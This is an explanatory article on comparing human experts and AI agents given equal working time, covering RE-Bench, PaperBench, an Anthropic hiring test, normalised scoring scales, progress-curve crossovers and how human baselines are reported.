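# Comparing people and AI agents over the same working time

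## What it means to give a person and an agent the same eight hours

In an equal-time comparison, researchers give a skilled person and an AI system the same task and the same number of hours, then score the results on one scale. Most of the tasks come from software engineering and machine learning research, where a program can do the scoring. Eight hours is a common limit because it is one working day. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, chose it for RE-Bench, a 2024 set of seven research-engineering tasks. Both human experts and language models attempted them.

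Giving each side eight hours would be a fair enough rule between two people, but a language model uses an hour very differently from a person. The rule also doesn't specify which hours count, how fast a computer each side gets, or how many points a given improvement earns.

### Agents, harnesses and tokens

A language model on its own only turns text into more text. It has no memory between calls and no way to act (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026, *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*). An agent is a language model run in a loop by software called a harness. At each step, the model reads the state of the task and picks an action, and the harness carries it out on the computer and returns the result. The harness also manages what the model sees, compressing the record when it grows too long. The harness in that paper offers five tools: read a file, write a file, run a command, fetch a web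 page, and submit the answer. The run ends when the agent submits or the time is up.

Testing an agent requires a harness, so any evaluation of an agent evaluates the model and the harness together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* states. If an agent loses to experts over eight hours, that result applies to one model in one harness, and a different harness might change it.

Models read and write in tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. A token is about three-quarters of an English word, according to the rule of thumb in OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*. Many models also write reasoning tokens to work through the problem before giving the visible answer. The user never sees these, but they take time to produce and OpenAI bills them as output. Claude Sonnet 5, one of the models that Wiedmann and colleagues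 timed, produced about 84 tokens a second. At that speed, a page of prose would take about eight seconds.

### From pass or fail to a normalised score

Many coding tests are scored only as pass or fail. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used one, gives the agent a bug reported in a Python project. The solution passes if it fixes the failing tests and breaks none of the others. After that, more time can't raise the score. Researchers can record whether and when a participant succeeded before the deadline, but someone who nearly solved the problem gets the same zero as someone who never understood it.

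Open-ended tasks have no such end point. In one RE-Bench task, the participant receives working low-level code for a graphics chip (GPU) and has to make it run faster. Every speed-up raises the score, and there is nearly always another to look for. In *Can AIs do AI R&D?*, an interview recorded in December 2024 for the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, METR's Neev Parikh explained that the design aims for participants to get some score within a short time and for nobody to reach the maximum by the end of the eight hours. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2026) built the 36 tasks in *AutoLab* on much the same plan, with time limits from 2 to 12 hours.

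Some tasks combine pass/fail and continuous scoring. In *PaperBench*, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) asked participants to reproduce the results of published machine learning papers from scratch. Each requirement is pass or fail, but a paper has roughly a hundred to a few thousand of them, and the score is the weighted share that the participant meets. In practice, this behaves like a continuous score, which an equal-time comparison needs so that researchers can see who is ahead at any hour.

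The raw results come in awkward units: seconds for one task, prediction error for another. To average them, researchers convert each into a normalised score, which is 0 for the solution that every participant starts with and 1 for a strong reference solution. On a linear scale, for a result *m* where lower is better,

score = (start − *m*) / (start − reference).

Suppose a program takes 100 seconds at the start and 50 seconds in the reference solution. A participant who gets it down to 75 seconds scores (100 − 75) / (100 − 50) = 0.5. One who gets it down to 40 seconds scores 1.2. METR allows scores above 1, which some experts earned, while Xu and colleagues cap scores at 1.

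The designer of each RE-Bench task, usually something of a specialist in the subject, wrote the reference solution over a few days or even a week. So a score of 1 is well above what METR expected of a competent person in one working day.

The first half of the scale is also usually easier than the second. METR deliberately included easy improvements, because a test on which weak participants all score zero gives no information, and once those are made only the hard ones remain. The second half also requires a larger speedup for the same 0.5 points. Going from 100 seconds to 75 means making the program a third faster, while going from 75 to 50 means making it 50% faster. A participant who makes the easy improvements in the first 15 minutes can therefore have a respectable-looking score with most of the difficult work still undone.

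For tasks about speed, Xu and colleagues use a logarithmic scale instead, on which equal ratios of speed-up earn equal points:

score = ½ × log(start / *m*) / log(start / reference).

Here the reference solution scores 0.5, and a score of 1 requires a second speed-up of the same size, which in the example means running in 25 seconds. The 75-second program, which scored 0.5 on the linear scale, now scores about 0.21. Wiedmann and colleagues instead set 0 at the model's result without tools and 1 at the result of a published specialist program. A score of 0.5 may therefore mean something very different from one test to another.

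Both anchors also depend on the computer, and Xu and colleagues calibrated theirs for particular hardware. If someone moved the example program to a machine where it ran in 80 seconds but kept the old anchors, the program would score 0.4 without any change to its code.

### Counting a person's hours

The simplest count is elapsed time. A person who starts at nine and stops at five has used eight hours, including lunch. RE-Bench comes close to this, since its experts generally worked their eight hours at a stretch, though Parikh said that some spread them out. Somebody who splits the work over two days also gets a night to think about the problem, which isn't counted in the eight hours.

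Active work is a stricter measure because it leaves out breaks, but it is also harder to verify. For *Buildrix*, a set of tasks in building engineering, engineers reported afterwards that each task had taken them between 8 and 160 working hours. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) drew on timings of professionals whose screens and audio were recorded while they worked in the same software environment as the agents. They earned bonuses for finishing and for beating the other participants' times. Times recorded under a speed bonus probably differ from times that people report afterwards.

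Starace and colleagues used yet another method, counting both the hours people worked and the hours their computers ran experiments unattended. Their participants, who had or were studying for doctorates in machine learning, worked part-time over four weeks and logged their active time on a timesheet. Someone who started a fourteen-hour training run at six in the evening and read the result at eight the next morning would have added fourteen hours to the total without working during that time. This makes sense if the aim is to match an agent, whose clock also keeps running during experiments. But it greatly overstates human effort, since eight hours on such a timesheet could include much less thinking than eight hours at a desk.

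### Where an agent's hour goes

Elapsed time is an imperfect measure of an agent's work, even though an agent takes no breaks. It consists mainly of generating text and waiting for tools, and the waiting can easily take longer. Wiedmann and colleagues used the time stamps of their runs to separate the two, counting the time before each model response as generation and the time before each tool result as tool time.

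| Model | Tokens per second | Steps per minute | Generating text | Waiting for tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, small | 127 | 7.2 | 30% | 70% |
| Qwen3.5, medium | 83 | 6.0 | 41% | 59% |
| Qwen3.5, large | 70 | 6.1 | 45% | 55% |
| Step-3.7-Flash | 94 | 6.0 | 46% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84 | 3.6 | 27% | 73% |

Tools took between 54% and 73% of the time, depending on the model. If Claude Sonnet 5 kept the same proportions for eight hours, it would spend a little over two hours generating text and nearly six waiting for programs. That is a large assumption, because the runs lasted at most 20 minutes and all four tasks involved finding and operating a specialist scientific model on a GPU.

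The split varies with the kind of work. *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* (2026) reports that, across three sets of ordinary coding tasks, local tools took 39% of the time on average and the model took most of the rest. *Rethinking AI Cloud Infrastructure for Agentic Serving Systems* (2026) reports that tools took 13% to 48% of the time and the harness's own housekeeping took up to 9%. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes an extreme case, a project of about ten weeks in which training runs and queueing for machines took roughly 90% of the time and the agent was active for the remaining 10%.

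A few slow commands account for most of the waiting. In the coding sessions behind *TraceLab* (2026), tool calls longer than a minute made up 4.9% of Claude's calls but 92% of its tool time. How much of an agent's time goes to waiting therefore depends mainly on whether the task calls for long experiments. Most of RE-Bench's tasks need GPUs, so they presumably involve a lot of waiting.

People and agents wait for the same programs to finish, but a person can read the code or plan the next experiment in the meantime. In a simple loop, the model does nothing until the result arrives.

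This is also why hardware changes how much an agent gets done in an hour. If the agent goes through exactly the same steps with the 27/73 split, a server that generates text twice as fast cuts eight hours of work to about six hours and 55 minutes, while tools that run twice as fast cut it to about five hours and five minutes. In practice, the steps change too. The small Qwen model generated text almost twice as fast as the large one but took only slightly more steps per minute, because it used the speed for more and shorter steps.

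Evaluators cannot always keep the hardware equal. When Starace and colleagues ran short of the GPU they had planned to use, they gave people a faster one in four of the attempts. They expected little effect on the scores because the final check of every submission still ran on the slower GPU.

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) measures how much the machine an agent runs on can change its score. Anthropic ran one Claude model in one harness on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, and varied only the computing resources, chiefly memory. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no cap than under the strictest limits. Part of the gain came from fewer crashes, and part from approaches that only work with plenty of memory. Anthropic concluded that two agents with different resources and time limits "aren't taking the same test".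 Its engineers also had the impression that success rates vary with the time of day, probably because busy servers respond more slowly, but they didn't measure this. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench have since recalibrated time, processors and memory for version 4.0, aiming for limits that don't affect the scores.

An evaluator can exclude some of these delays from the agent's eight hours. Inspect, the testing software of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), has separate limits for clock time and working time. According to UK AISI's *Setting Limits*, working time excludes waits for a free connection to the model, failed requests and their retries, and pauses for a person to approve an action, but it includes the time ordinary commands take. So an agent's eight "active" hours, like a person's, can take much longer in clock time.

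### Equal in what respect, and for what purpose?

METR held time equal largely because that was simple. Parikh said that equal money would be another option, but that it would mean varying spending on labour and computing separately, which is hard to arrange with many paid experts. Some tests set separate limits on computing and time. In *TasteVal* (2026), an agent that directs experiments can use 40 hours of GPU time within 120 hours of clock time. When a test has several limits, two participants can have the same amount of one resource but very different amounts of another.

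Which kind of equality matters depends on the purpose of the comparison. METR wanted to know whether models could automate AI research, since a model that can do that may be able to speed up its own improvement. Starace and colleagues offered their test for a similar use, as a measure of autonomy for the safety frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. There is a strong case for using elapsed time for this purpose, because the concern is how soon research gets done, and an agent can work through the night.

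An employer choosing between an engineer and an agent would care about the hours on the payroll, which an overnight experiment doesn't lengthen. The engineers in *Buildrix* (2026) scored 84 on average and completed every task. The agents scored 78 and succeeded in 79% of runs, at an average of nine minutes and $0.58 per run. Nine minutes of machine time and 8 to 160 hours of reported human work are different quantities, but the gap is so wide that no method of counting hours would close it. If an agent needed six hours and an engineer needed ten, the method could decide which came out ahead.

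Another reason to compare people and agents is to track progress from one year's models to the next, which was the purpose of METR's 2025 timings. For this, measuring the same way each year may matter more than perfect fairness between person and machine. If this year's agent runs on faster servers than last year's, some of its gain over the same eight hours comes from the servers. Someone forecasting how quickly AI will change research would want to include that part of the gain, but someone studying the models themselves would not.

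## Progress curves that cross: the studies that timed both people and agents

A progress curve plots a participant's best score so far against the time, tokens or money spent. Because it tracks the best score, it never falls. If a participant scores 0.3 in the first hour, breaks the program in the second and scores 0.5 in the third, the curve runs 0.3, 0.3, 0.5.

Separate progress curves for people and agents show who is ahead at every time budget, not only at the deadline. The crossover is the budget at which the curves meet. In studies that found a crossover, agents led before it and people led after it. The same task and participants can therefore have one winner under a two-hour limit and another under an eight-hour limit.

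METR (2026) notes that the curves cross only if the returns to extra spending shrink faster for agents than for people. An agent that starts ahead and keeps pace stays ahead. METR found crossings in its own RE-Bench and in PaperBench.

### RE-Bench: seven tasks, eight hours

Each of the seven tasks involves making a program faster, lowering a model's loss (its prediction error), or raising a model's rate of wins or solved problems. The list below follows *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, which reused the tasks in 2025.

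| Task | What the participant has to do | Raw measure |
|---|---|---|
| Optimize LLM Foundry | Speed up a script that gives a model further training, without changing what the script does | Logarithm of the running time |
| Optimize a Kernel | Write fast GPU code for a running-total calculation | Logarithm of the running time |
| Fix Embedding | Repair a language model whose internal word codes are in the wrong order | Logarithm of (loss − 1.5) |
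| Scaling Law Experiment | Predict the best settings for a training run, using only runs less than one-fiftieth as large | Loss at the chosen settings plus the error in the predicted loss |
| Restricted Architecture MLM | Build a language model without division or exponentiation | Logarithm of (loss − 1.5) |
| Finetune GPT-2 for QA | Train a small, early language model to answer questions | Share of comparisons won, with another model as judge |
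| Scaffolding for Rust Codecontest | Get GPT-3.5 to solve programming-contest problems in the language Rust | Share of 175 problems solved |

Some of these tasks are contrived. For example, nobody in practice has to build a language model without division. METR's Neev Parikh told The Cognitive Revolution that the rule was meant to make the usual tricks useless, so that participants had to reason about what could replace them.

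METR recruited its experts from professional contacts, students in top doctoral programmes, and applicants for its own engineering jobs who had passed earlier rounds. It matched each person to a task that suited their background, and most people attempted only one. METR told them to get the highest score they could in the time.

In RE-Bench, agents worked in the same environment and under the same rules as the people. A task used at most six GPUs, and the Rust task needed none. Both groups could go online and check their scores as they worked. The people could also use ChatGPT and similar AI tools available in 2024, which METR says may have biased their scores upwards.

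Agents typically made some progress within 15 minutes. People achieved very little in the first two hours, which they spent mostly getting familiar with the task. After that their scores rose steeply, while agents often got stuck repeating an approach that had already failed. Given 30 minutes, the agents averaged between 0 and 0.2 on the normalised scale. At eight hours, they scored between roughly the 10th and 40th percentiles of the human experts. People must therefore have overtaken them between the second hour and the eighth.

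With the largest budget, 64 hours, one of the best agents averaged a score of about 0.6, fairly close to what people averaged in eight hours. On the kernel task, OpenAI's o1-preview produced the best solution of any participant, human or AI. No person caught up on that task within the eight hours, and a crossover calculated from the average of seven tasks can hide an exception like this.

Every human run stopped at eight hours, and METR constructed the rest of the human curve by sampling. For the 16-hour point, it repeatedly drew two of the people who had attempted a task, kept the better score of each pair, and averaged the results. It calculated the 64-hour point the same way, using the best score from groups of eight. The agents' scores at the longest times also come from picking the best of many separate runs.

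This makes the human curve beyond eight hours hard to interpret. It estimates the best result from several experts working one day each, rather than how far one expert would get in several days. A person who carried on would build on the first day's work, whereas each new person starts from nothing. But drawing more people raises the chance of including someone exceptional, so the true curve for long human effort could be above or below METR's. Only the first eight hours show the progress people make as they keep working, and fortunately the crossover falls within them.

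### PaperBench: people pull ahead after a day

In PaperBench, Starace and colleagues tracked people and agents for longer. Eight participants attempted four of the benchmark's 20 papers, working on the ones they felt most confident about. Each paper had three independent attempts. After a week, the researchers graded the attempts and let only the best one on each paper continue. They used that attempt for the human score.

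The agent was o1, a 2024 reasoning model from OpenAI, in a harness that prevented it from stopping early and prompted it to take one step at a time. It ran for 36 hours. The researchers saved its work every hour and graded the versions from hours 1, 3, 6, 12 and 36.

In PaperBench, unlike in RE-Bench, neither the people nor the agents could see the marking scheme or check their score as they worked, so they could not tell whether a late change had made things worse. The PaperBench curves therefore show the score of each saved version, and they can fall, unlike a strict progress curve.

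o1 led at first but mostly levelled off after the first hour. People rose slowly in the early hours and were ahead after 24. On the three papers where the human attempts went on to 48 hours, people scored 41.4% and o1 scored 26.6%. (The attempt at the fourth paper ended at hour 24, so the final comparison leaves it out.) More time did very little for o1. Over the whole benchmark its average was 24.4% with a 12-hour limit and 26.0% with a 36-hour limit.

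Split by type of requirement, the best human attempts scored 72.4% on writing the right code, 20.4% on getting it to run, and 8.9% on matching the published results. o1's 36-hour runs scored 42.4%, 7.4% and 1.4%, though these figures may not cover exactly the same papers. Even the best human attempts had reproduced few of the results after 48 hours, and much of their score was credit for code that looked correct.

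The comparison also favours people in one respect, because the human curve follows the best of three attempts while the o1 curve averages three repeats. If both curves showed an average, or both showed the best of three, people would presumably have needed longer to catch up. o1 also has no grade between hours 12 and 36, so its score at hour 24 is interpolated. That matters less, because o1 was barely improving by then.

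A crossover after 24 hours and one within eight hours don't necessarily conflict. Starace and colleagues estimated that an expert needs at least several days to replicate a paper, while METR designed its tasks to fit in one working day. The two studies also counted people's hours differently. The crossover time depends on the task and on how hours are counted, so there is no reason to expect the same number elsewhere.

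### A hiring test that kept changing its verdict

Anthropic unintentionally produced a comparison of this kind through a take-home test for performance engineers, whose job is to make AI programs run fast on specialised chips. *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* (Tristan Hume, 2026) describes the test. Candidates, who may use AI tools, receive a slow program for a simulated chip and try to reduce the number of clock cycles it needs. More than 1,000 people have completed the test since early 2024.

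The test originally had a four-hour limit. By May 2025, more than half of the candidates would have done better to hand the whole problem to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude Opus 4 then beat almost everyone within the limit. Hume changed the test to start where Opus 4 began to struggle and shortened it to two hours, mainly because four hours was hard to schedule. That version lasted several months, until Claude Opus 4.5 matched the best human result at two hours, which came from someone who had relied heavily on Claude 4.

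With unlimited time, people still won. The fastest human solution was well ahead of anything Claude had achieved when Hume's account appeared in January 2026. The published cycle counts, where lower is better, trace part of the agents' curve:

| Model and set-up | Time | Clock cycles |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's testing harness | Many hours | 2,164 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, casual session (about equal to the best person in two hours) | 2 hours | 1,790 |
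| Claude Opus 4.5, testing harness | 2 hours | 1,579 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, testing harness | 11.5 hours | 1,487 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, improved harness | Many hours | 1,363 |

Opus 4.5 kept improving, but slowly. Another nine and a half hours in the testing harness cut its cycle count by about 6%, whereas moving from a casual session to that harness had cut it by about 12% with no extra time. In the casual session, Opus 4.5 had stopped after concluding that it had hit a hard limit, and it found the way past only after Hume told it what cycle count was possible.

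The human curve has one published point, at two hours. Hume doesn't report the cycle count for the human record or how many hours it took. The crossover with the best person therefore comes sometime after two hours, possibly at six hours or at sixty.

Hume compared Opus 4.5 with the top result from a large pool of applicants. The agent was already ahead of a typical applicant at the end of the test, and nothing published shows whether that applicant would ever have caught up.

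### What moves a crossover

The scoring scale is one influence on when the curves cross if researchers average over several tasks. For one person and one agent on a single task, changing the scale can't move the crossover, because any scale that ranks the results in the same order will put the two level at the same moment.

The choice of scoring scale can change whether an agent is still ahead of a person after four hours, even when the programs they produced are the same. Suppose there are two tasks, each with a starting program that runs in 100 seconds and a reference solution that runs in 50. After four hours, an agent has cut both programs to 70 seconds, while a person has cut one to 45 seconds and made the other no faster. On a linear scale from 0 at the start to 1 at the reference, the agent averages 0.60 and the person 0.55. On a logarithmic scale with the same endpoints, the agent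 averages 0.51 and the person 0.58.

METR's list measures its two speed tasks by the logarithm of running time, although Parikh accepted a simpler description in seconds during the interview. Two of the loss tasks subtract 1.5 from the loss and then take the logarithm. Going from 2.5 to 2.0 therefore raises the score as much as going from 2.0 to 1.75, since each step halves the remaining distance to 1.5. Small improvements late in the day can raise the score a lot, which makes the human curve steeper in the later hours than it would be in raw loss.

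These choices remain a problem in newer benchmarks. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a set of long engineering tasks for agents, acknowledges that its scores depend on each task's metric, baseline and estimated ceiling.

The difficulty range has a more direct effect. A fast agent makes the easy improvements in RE-Bench's tasks in the first few minutes, so removing those improvements from the tasks eliminates much of its early lead. Hume did roughly this by restarting the test at the point where Opus 4 began to struggle, and the test again separated strong candidates from the model until a better model came out.

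Hume's current version consists of puzzles in a tiny, unusual programming language, and Opus 4.5 failed the first one. Colleagues who had spent less time with the puzzles than Hume could still outperform the model. Neither people nor the model had changed since the previous version, but the new test contained much less that resembled the model's training data. *OWE-Bench* also selected its tasks partly because agents struggled with them, which tends to make people look better than a random sample of engineering work would.

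The results also depend on which people were tested. Parikh thought that the world's best specialists, many of whom worked at AI companies and whom METR could not recruit, would have scored well above METR's experts. Including them would have lowered the agents' percentile rank and moved the crossover earlier.

Familiarity with the work can matter as much as talent. On a few real issues from one of METR's code repositories, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. One fix took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81 minutes, and both versions earned full marks. An agent that needed half an hour for the same fix would beat the contractor but lose to the maintainer. RE-Bench and PaperBench both used people who were new to the task, so their crossovers apply to capable newcomers. A team that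 knows its own code would probably overtake an agent much sooner.

The choice of agent isn't neutral either, because it depends on the harness. In PaperBench, the harness that kept o1 working raised its 12-hour average from 13.2% to 24.4% but lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 21.0% to 16.1%. Claude scored higher with the ordinary harness and o1 with the other, so the harness determined which agent was the natural one to compare with the human participants. PaperBench rightly gave o1 the harness that suited it, but nobody knows how much higher o1 would have scored with a better one.

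A modest error in either score can shift the crossover a long way when both curves are still rising at similar rates. The same error shifts it only slightly when a steep human curve crosses an agent curve that has gone flat, as in PaperBench.

Both studies are small (seven tasks in one, four papers in the other), so it seems safest to trust the shape of the curves and treat the hour at which they cross as approximate. Two research groups saw agents lead early and people lead late on quite different tasks, which is decent evidence about the agents they tested.

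### The agents of 2024 and 2025 are history

Later models are far more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1-preview and o1, and the plateau after the first hour is a finding about o1 specifically. The human curves should hold up better, since people still need time to read a paper or learn a codebase. They are still somewhat dated, because the participants had AI assistants and today's are much stronger.

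Several results from 2026 suggest that agents now keep improving for longer. In *ResearchGym* (2026), which set agents real AI research problems, most of the gains still came early, but progress typically levelled off after about nine hours. *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a 23-hour run in which the researchers' system, AiScientist, carried out 74 rounds of experiments on detecting insults in text. It beat its own best score 18 times, raising it from 0.903 to 0.982. The score measures how well the program ranked insults above harmless comments, and 1 is perfect. Although this was a single run that the researchers chose as an illustration, and its scores come from the validation data that guided the work, the 2024 and 2025 studies reported nothing comparable.

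Chen and colleagues also ran the full PaperBench with a 24-hour limit. AiScientist averaged 33.7% with the model GLM-5, and OpenAI's Codex harness averaged 29.5% with GPT-5.5. These scores don't establish that people, at 41.4%, are still ahead, because the human figure covers only three papers, while the agents' scores cover all 20 and were graded by a different model. The paper's own introduction makes a similar comparison, between 21% for the best agent of 2025 and 41% for people. It is unknown whether people would still overtake a current agent on those three papers. Finding out would require running the agent on the same papers with the same grader.

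A 2026 METR comparison plots progress curves for both people and agents, but against money spent instead of hours. METR set six models to work on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 levelled off almost at once, while GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 kept finding improvements as spending reached thousands of dollars. People still came out ahead at larger budgets, though METR estimated the human curve from interviews and past contributions and didn't time anyone. A tenfold change in the assumed cost of human progress moved the budget at which people overtook Opus 4.8 from $120 to $14,400.

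The same July 2026 note from METR says that current agents are well described as ahead of people at low budgets and behind them at high ones. It cites RE-Bench and PaperBench, but both tested older agents, so they can't show how current ones compare. The NanoGPT curves support the claim better, but they cover only one contest.

*OWE-Bench* found that the time limit also changes how agents rank against each other, so a ranking at two hours may not hold at twelve. Each model has its own crossover point with people, so it is imprecise to speak of a single one for agents in general.

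METR expects that the human and agent curves will eventually stop crossing, because agents' returns will no longer shrink faster than people's. The crossover would then be undefined, since there would be no budget beyond which people are the better choice. METR suggests measuring agents the way economists measure human research effort, by what each further 1% of improvement costs.

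## Why people start slowly and keep improving

After two hours, the human experts in RE-Bench had made very little measurable progress, but by the eighth hour they were ahead of the agents. The usual explanation is that people spend the early part of the work learning what the program does, how the scoring works and what others have tried on similar problems, none of which raises the score.

Other things can flatten a progress curve. Someone without the skills for a task also scores nothing at first, but their curve then rises slowly and levels off low. Unfamiliar tools slow people down whenever they come up, which can be in the fifth hour as easily as the first. Failed ideas leave flat stretches at any point, even for people who know the program thoroughly. Orientation happens at the start, and most of it should disappear when the same person does a second task in the same code. Giving people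 that second task would be the cleanest way to measure orientation, but most RE-Bench participants did only one.

### What the early reading is worth

METR's Neev Parikh told The Cognitive Revolution that this early reading helped later. In RE-Bench's Fix Embedding task, for example, participants got a broken model with shuffled word codes and a smaller model that worked, but METR didn't tell them what was wrong with the broken one. A participant who starts retraining at once will probably see the score rise slowly. One who spends two hours comparing the models scores nothing in that time, but after discovering the shuffle can reverse it and restore the model's original performance in one step.

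Parikh's account is an informed impression, because METR didn't record the RE-Bench sessions and had only the scores and notes that people logged as they worked. Some of the slow start may come from people's typing speed, since an agent can write a first solution in about three minutes.

METR recorded people working on HCAST, a separate set of software tasks that take from a minute to 30 hours. According to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, staff watched 50 of the recordings. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three-quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. They also spent over a quarter of their time reminding themselves of things they had once known, such as how to forward a network port.

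Hume reports that applicants taking Anthropic's two-hour hiring test typically spent half the time reading before they started optimising. If they needed the same hour under the original four-hour limit, reading took up only a quarter of the test. Shortening a test therefore mostly cuts working time, which favours whoever reads fastest.

### Seventy hours for one record, ten minutes for another

METR interviewed two prolific contributors to the NanoGPT speedrun, one of whom had set 18 records. That contributor's first record took about 70 hours, mostly spent learning the program and the submission process. The last took about 10 minutes, though the contributor called that unrepresentative.

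The two contributors estimated that six of the other records took between 5 and 40 hours each, or about 24 on average. One took 5 hours because a one-line change worked after about two attempts. Another took around 28 hours over a Christmas break, when the contributor tried about 30 ideas and most failed. Both contributors had been working on the problem for months by then, so they hardly needed orientation. A progress curve for those days would still have stayed flat for a long time and then jumped, much like the curve of a newcomer who had spent time reading first.

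Neither contributor felt that they found improvements faster with experience. Their tools and intuitions got better, but the remaining ideas got harder to find. So getting oriented seems to have taken them a lot of time once, while dead ends took time on nearly every record. If the same holds for RE-Bench, people spend part of the first two hours, when their scores stay flat, on ordinary research that even an insider would have to do.

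The hours per record also leave out time spent thinking and chatting about ideas. The contributor with 18 records estimated another 500 hours of this over the year, an average of about 28 hours per record, which is more than the average the two reported for the work itself. An expert taking an eight-hour test has likewise done years of such thinking, none of which counts towards the eight hours. These figures are rough because they come from two people's memories. The contributor who estimated 25 hours for one record thought it could have been anything from 20 to 35.

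### Arriving with the code already in your head

An employee usually knows the code before starting a task. METR uses "context" to mean what the employee knows and an outside expert doesn't: which bugs have come up before, where things are in the code, and whether the organisation would prefer a quick patch or a thorough repair.

The contractors lacked this context and took 5 to 18 times as long as METR's maintainers to fix the same issues. That range comes from only four pairs of timings.

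| Issue | Maintainer | Contractor | Difference | Contractor's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing-file error | 5 min | 81 min | 76 min | 1.0 |
| Change to a statistical resampling step | 20 min | 113 min | 93 min | 0.25 |
| Part of a two-part issue (the contractor had a slight variant) | 5 min | 69 min | 64 min | 1.0 |
| Simple comments in ten files | 5 min | 93 min | 88 min | 0.75 |

A score of 1 means that the maintainers would have accepted the work as it stood. The ratios differ by a factor of more than three, but the differences in minutes are all between 64 and 93. This looks more like a fixed delay of a little over an hour than a slowdown proportional to the length of the task. An extra 80 minutes is far longer than a five-minute fix itself but adds only 17% to an eight-hour job.

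A small check in the same METR paper fits this reading. The time estimates in SWE-bench Verified are for an engineer who has had a few hours to get to know the code. METR's contractors, who had no such preparation, took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes on four fixes estimated at under 15 minutes. On two fixes estimated at one to four hours, they took two to three hours. But six fixes and four pairs are very little data, and the contractor who scored 0.25 would have needed longer to finish properly. Larger jobs may also require knowledge that nobody can pick up in an hour. METR notes that junior engineers often take weeks to become useful to a company.

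Some of the contractors' extra time came from unfamiliarity with tools or statistics rather than from orientation. For example, some asked what DVC (a tool for managing data files) was, or what bootstrapping meant. The 2024 agents that METR tested knew such things but struggled with the wider codebase. In about 30 attempts, they never managed to add the comments to the ten files. Their success rates were roughly what the contractors' times would predict, and lower than the maintainers' times would predict.

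METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes its human times as those of a new hire or freelancer, and says they probably overstate how long an expert would need. An agent that matches eight hours of an outsider's work has therefore matched what a newcomer does on their first day. That standard is right for a company that would otherwise hire a freelancer for a single job, but too low for METR's own question of whether agents can take over work from an AI company's researchers, who already know their training code.

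### Who takes part, and why they try

The choice of people affects the result through their skill as well as their context. METR's participants were probably more skilled than the average engineer, which raises the human scores and offsets some of the disadvantage of being new to the code. Matching people to tasks that suit them, as METR did in RE-Bench, also raises their scores. This matching is useful for comparing agents with experts, but the scores then provide little information about a typical engineer.

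Pay can also encourage people to stop early. In HCAST, people earned more by guessing quickly or by abandoning a hard task for a more promising one. About 460 attempts produced 286 successes, and the success rate on the longer tasks was often below half. METR paid people for up to eight hours per task, yet their success rate fell to 50% on tasks of about an hour and a half. METR considers this result artificially low because many people seem to have quit for reasons unrelated to ability.

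Counting those failures makes people look worse than they are. METR averages only the times of successful attempts, which avoids this problem but makes people look faster than they are, because those who are slow or stuck drop out of the average. This is less of a problem for RE-Bench, because people had a fixed eight hours and gained nothing on the task itself by leaving early.

The effect of motivation could be large. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, a forum post, argues that METR's human success rates are a useful yardstick for agents despite these faults. In a related discussion, *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, one participant estimates that if properly motivated people did about twice as well on the longest tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 would match human reliability only on tasks of up to about 36 minutes. The estimated date at which AI reaches the human level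 at every task length would move much less, from early to late 2026. The factor of two is an assumption, and measuring it would require new tests with better pay.

Hume had no such trouble with motivation. Applicants wanted the job, and many worked past the four-hour limit because they were enjoying themselves.

Letting people use AI tools usually raises their scores, as it may have in RE-Bench. In HCAST, METR threw out attempts that used forbidden AI tools. Scores earned with AI help are too high as a measure of what people can do alone, but they are closer to how engineers actually work. If the person and the agent use the same model, the difference between their scores shows what the person adds. However, METR also cites evidence that people with AI assistance can do worse than people without it. Hume worried that applicants who tried to steer Claude would always be a step behind, working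 out what it had done after the fact.

### What a report on human participants should contain

Because there are so many choices to make, some researchers leave people out. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), a test in which agents build financial spreadsheets, gives no human pass rate because there is no standard for how experienced the people should be, how long they should have, or whether someone should review their work first. It instead estimates how long a person would need, but those estimates also depend on how experienced the person is assumed to be.

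Researchers can instead make the choices and publish them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out a standard, drawn up in consultation with 23 experts, for reporting tests of dangerous chemical and biological knowledge in AI models. Its requirements for human baselines would also suit most other subjects.

| | Minimum | For full credit |
|---|---|---|
| People | Number and qualifications, including the field of any "experts" | How the researchers recruited them, and any likely bias in the sample |
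| Results | Summary statistics, such as the mean | Uncertainty, the reason for choosing those statistics, and any important differences from the AI's test |
| Conditions | Time allowed and resources available | Incentives, time actually spent, and problems such as poor effort |

Developers who publish no human baseline should explain why and offer another point of comparison. McCaslin and colleagues expect most good reasons to be that a baseline is infeasible or uninformative. In their invented example of a well-reported baseline, 15 experts get eight hours each. They get that long because a pilot with three others suggested it was enough, which is a better reason for choosing eight hours than the length of a working day.

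Companies did not yet fully meet the standard when it came out. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three reports from spring 2025 with the standard and found that many of the details appeared inconsistently and a few appeared in none of the reports.

The standard has no separate item for how well people knew the material beforehand, or for when their scores first began to change. This matters little for questions that take a few minutes each, but it is a serious gap for an eight-hour engineering task, because a newcomer who read for two hours could finish with the same score as an insider who spent two hours on a bad idea.

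### Taking the two hours out

Suppose a person and an agent work on the same task for eight hours and get the invented scores below. The last column shifts the person's scores two hours earlier, as if the person had already known the code at the start.

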